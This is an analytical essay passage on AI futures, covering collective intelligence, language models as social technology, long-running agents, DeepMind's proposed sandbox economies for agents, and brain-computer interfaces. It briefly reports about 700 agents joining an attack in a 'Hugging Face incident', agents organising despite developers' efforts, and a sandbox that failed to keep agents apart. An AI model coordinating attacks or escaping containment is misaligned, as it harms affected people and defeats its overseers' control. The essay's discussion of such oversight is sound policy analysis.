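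The historical argument for this view is also incomplete. Language and writing made people far more capable without changing their brains, but chimpanzees live in groups too and have never developed writing. The quality of individual minds evidently matters as well as how they are organised. AI developers can improve both at once, which no earlier society could do.

### Markets, bureaucracies and sacks of grain

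In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the idea of a coming machine mind more firmly. They regard large language models as a social technology, a way of organising relations between people, like markets and bureaucracies. On this view, a person who asks a chatbot for advice is dealing indirectly with the many people whose writing trained it. The two views share some origins, because James Evans co-wrote an earlier paper with Farrell and Shalizi on the same theme.

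These technologies all use "coarse-graining", which means replacing something complicated with a summary that keeps only some of its features. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know about a product. A census reduces millions of lives to a few categories. A language model summarises the patterns in an enormous amount of text. Beer's bakery managers do the same when they report only the sales figures that fall outside an expected range.

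Every summary loses information, and some people gain from what it leaves out. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of Chicago's nineteenth-century grain market, where traders sorted wheat into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Suppose the top grade allows up to 2% dirt. The owner of a grain store buys 200 bushels with 1% dirt at $1.00 each and 100 bushels with 4% dirt at $0.90 each. The mixture contains 2% dirt, so all 300 bushels sell as top grade for $300, which is $10 more than the owner paid. That gain comes at the expense of the farmer with the dirtier wheat, who may find it hard to explain what went wrong.

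Farrell and Shalizi expect similar quarrels over AI, and they doubt that it can replace a bureaucracy. Officials must constantly choose between aims that have no common measure, such as supplying an army and supplying civilians, and training a model to maximise a score cannot determine how much each aim should count. People also learn to manipulate whatever their superiors measure. Provincial officials in China have inflated economic figures to win promotion, and Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to find ways to make reports written by AI flatter them too. A system that performs well on average may also miss an unusual complaint that reveals a new problem.

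These are good reasons to doubt that software could run a government, and most of them would still hold with better models. An AI system's skill at logistics does not settle whether hospitals matter more than roads, because that is for people to decide. But the same argument is less reassuring about what AI systems might do when somebody has given them a clear target.

### What long-running agents do to both views

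Farrell and Shalizi may be right that markets, bureaucracies and existing AI all lack anything one could reasonably call intentions, but a system can pursue a target without them, as a thermostat does. Some AI agents now work for hours without human direction, and an agent that tries another method when the first fails behaves much more like Wiener's bottle factory than like a library or a census.

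They also describe language models as nothing more than summaries of text that developers have adjusted to sound natural and carry out complex tasks. The adjustment matters more than this suggests, because developers reward models for completing tasks, which teaches them to get results as well as to predict words. Farrell and Shalizi cite research in which models became less coherent the longer they reasoned. If that held for all long tasks, large groups of agents would probably end up pursuing different goals, but in the Hugging Face incident about 700 agents joined in the same attack.

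The incident fits the view of Evans and colleagues better, since the agents formed something like a society. But it also shows that such a society can form despite its developers' efforts to prevent it, and before anyone has built the institutions meant to govern it.

They also claim that planning for a single dominant mind may lead to policies against a technology that will never exist. But a world with billions of agents could have one dominant system. Millions of people write web pages and billions search them, but one company runs most of the searches. Similarly, if all the agents ran on one developer's model, a single company would control them.

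Whether one developer could pull far ahead depends largely on how fast the others can copy it. Suppose ten developers each start with one unit of AI capacity. Nine of them double their capacity every year, and the tenth doubles its capacity every six months. After three years, the tenth has 2⁶ = 64 units and the others have 2³ = 8 each, or 72 in total. After four years, it has 256 and they have 144 in total. But if the other nine can copy its methods six months later, each always has half as much capacity as the leader, and the leader's share of the total stays at 2/11, or about 18%.

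AI developers have copied each other quickly so far, because researchers change jobs and competitors can study a product once it is on sale. A developer that kept its best system for internal use would be harder to copy. Intelligence may therefore not stay plural as it has in the past, and governments might have to protect that plurality, as they protect competition between ordinary companies.

### Rules for a market of agents

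*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes more specific proposals for institutions for agents. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Tomašev and colleagues think it could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills, though no single agent would qualify as AGI. A developer that tested each agent separately could therefore miss it.

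Under one proposal, AI agents would trade with one another in "sandbox economies", markets with controlled connections to the outside world. Each agent would have a lasting identity and a reputation, and would bear some of the costs it imposed on others. Auditors could examine records of its transactions. Automatic circuit breakers would halt activity that spread too quickly, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall sharply.

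Such a rule might work through a deposit. Suppose an agent can gain $100 for its owner by cheating, and the market catches one cheat in five. If a caught agent forfeits a $1,000 deposit, cheating costs $200 on average, which is more than it gains. Reputation alone would not deter cheating if the owner could abandon the agent and register a new one for free. On Moltbook, the average owner had about 88 agents, so a market would also have to record who owns each one.

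These proposals are more practical than a general call for checks and balances, and a company could try them on a small scale. Their weak point is the sandbox that separates the market from the outside world. OpenAI mistakenly thought it had kept its agents apart. Even a secure sandbox has to let something through, because agents that can't affect the outside world are of little use. A company whose sandbox let more through would finish its work sooner, so Critch's competitive pressure would apply to the sandbox too.

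### Should people merge with AI?

Musk's own remedy is to change the people by connecting their brains more directly to computers. On Rogan's podcast in 2018, he argued that a person with a phone is already partly a machine, but that the connection between the two is a "tiny straw" because people type so slowly with their thumbs. He said a much faster connection would let people join with AI instead of being left behind by it. He had co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly for this purpose.

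Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimated how fast people work in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. A very good typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each character of English carries only about 1 bit, because the earlier letters make it easy to guess, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for other activities, including memory contests and video games. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, roughly 100 million times as much.

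If Zheng and Meister are right, the brain decides what to write at about the speed the fingers can write it, so the fingers are not the main bottleneck. They concluded that Musk might as well use a telephone. Neuralink's early results are consistent with this. In 2024 the company reported that its first patient, who is paralysed, had moved a cursor at 8 bits a second by its own measure, while its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. This is a wonderful result for someone who can't use a mouse, but it gives no sign that an implant would make a healthy person faster.

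Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski (2025) replied that the brain as a whole works at more than 10 bits a second. The 10-bit estimate covers deliberate choices but leaves out the rapid control of the body, such as the small corrections that keep a person upright on a moving bus. An implant might be able to use some of that extra capacity, for example to control a robotic arm. The extra capacity would do less to support Musk's argument, because people would presumably want to guide AI through their deliberate choices.

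Guiding a powerful system does not necessarily take many bits either. Ten bits are enough to choose one of 1,024 plans, but the difficulty is knowing which one to choose. Someone who checked one decision every second for eight hours a day would need at least 95 years to check the decisions Anthropic's agents made in a month. A faster connection would shorten this only if it also helped the person understand each decision sooner.

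Perhaps a future implant could speed up thought itself, but that would require a much deeper change to the brain than a faster way to send messages. Even then, the biological part might remain the slowest. Musk forecast in 2026 that companies without people will outperform those with "people in the loop", which implies that a company would do better without the merged person.
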